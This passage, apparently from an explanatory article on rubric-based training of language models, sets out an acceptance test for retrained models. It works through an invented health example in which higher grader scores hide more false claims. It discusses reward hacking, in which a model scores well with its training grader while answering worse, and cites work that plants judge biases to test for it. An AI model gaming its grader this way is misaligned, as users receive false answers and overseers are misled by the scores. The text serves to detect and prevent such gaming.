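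The checklist study offers the most relevant remedy for vagueness. In early experiments, its models sometimes wrote a high-level overview instead of the answer, so the researchers added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly and without unnecessary information. Defects in the rubric itself are best repaired before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) also proposes.

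### An acceptance test

Any repair, including a change to SFT data or preference pairs, can be tested by running the old and new models on the same prompts at the settings users get.

1. Draw about 300 new prompts from the model's logs. They must not have been used to train the model, write the rubric or choose the checkpoint.
2. Have a grader from a different model family, which played no part in training, score the answers with the rubric and then compare them without it.
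3. Check the claims in both sets of answers with the same fact-checker. Record factual precision, the number of false claims and the share of answers that contain any.
4. Collect 20 answers from each model to each of a dozen prompts, and compare the effective number of ideas.
5. Have people read the paired answers in random order, without formatting or model names. They mark vague answers and say which answer they would rather have received.

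The human reading matters because independent model judges can disagree sharply. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judges compare a model's science answers from before and after rubric training. When ties and inconsistent verdicts are excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the old model's answer in 1 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90 per cent. An automated comparison of the old and retrained models can also suggest side effects for the human readers to look for.

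The developer should set limits before seeing any results. For example, the share of vague answers might have to fall by at least 10 percentage points, while the share of answers with a false claim may rise by no more than 5. The whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in false claims should lie below 5 points, because a small test can easily miss a real increase.

A developer can check the acceptance test by running it on a model with a known fault. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) produce such models in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a known bias in the judge during training. For instance, if the judge gives extra credit for disclaimers, the test should reject the resulting model.

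### Fewer vague answers, more false ones

Suppose a developer has trained a model to be more specific about health and gets these invented results.

| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the training grader | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Score from the unused grader | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Vague answers | 90 of 300 | 45 of 300 |
| Answers with a false claim | 36 of 300 | 71 of 300 |
| Factual precision | 98.3% of 2,400 claims | 97.5% of 3,600 claims |
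| Effective number of ideas | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Preferred by blind readers | 43% | 57% |

The new model does better on most measures in the table. Its precision has fallen by less than a point, but the number of false claims has risen from 40 to 90. At the old error rate, its 3,600 claims would include 60 false ones. So 20 of the 50 extra false claims come from the model making more claims, and the other 30 come from its higher error rate.

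Counting both faults together shows what happened to the vague answers.

| Answer | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, no false claim | 180 | 189 |
| Specific, with a false claim | 30 | 66 |
| Vague, no false claim | 84 | 40 |
| Vague, with a false claim | 6 | 5 |

The new model gives 45 more specific answers, but only 9 more that are also free of false claims. If 40 prompts gained such an answer and 31 lost one, the improvement is 3 points with a margin of error of 5.5, so there may be no improvement. The rise in answers with a false claim is much clearer. If 50 prompts gained a false claim and 15 lost one, the rise is 11.7 points with a margin of error of 5.1. This exceeds the 5-point limit, so the new model fails the test. The blind readers' preference doesn't change this result, because they judged how useful the answers seemed and didn't look up the claims.

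If there had been no limit, the decision would depend on how much harm a false answer does compared with a vague one. The new model gives 45 fewer vague answers and 35 more with a false claim, so it is better only if a false answer does less than about 1.3 times the harm of a vague one (45 divided by 35). That might be true for party ideas but not for health advice. Reading the false claims also helps, since a wrong date in a story about bus crews matters less than a wrong dose.

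The developer should keep the old model for now and test earlier checkpoints from the same run, which may have gained some specificity before the errors increased. If none passes, the developer could retrain with accuracy as an essential criterion, graded by a fact-checker, and give credit for a less precise claim when the model isn't sure of the detail. Each new attempt needs fresh prompts for its final test.
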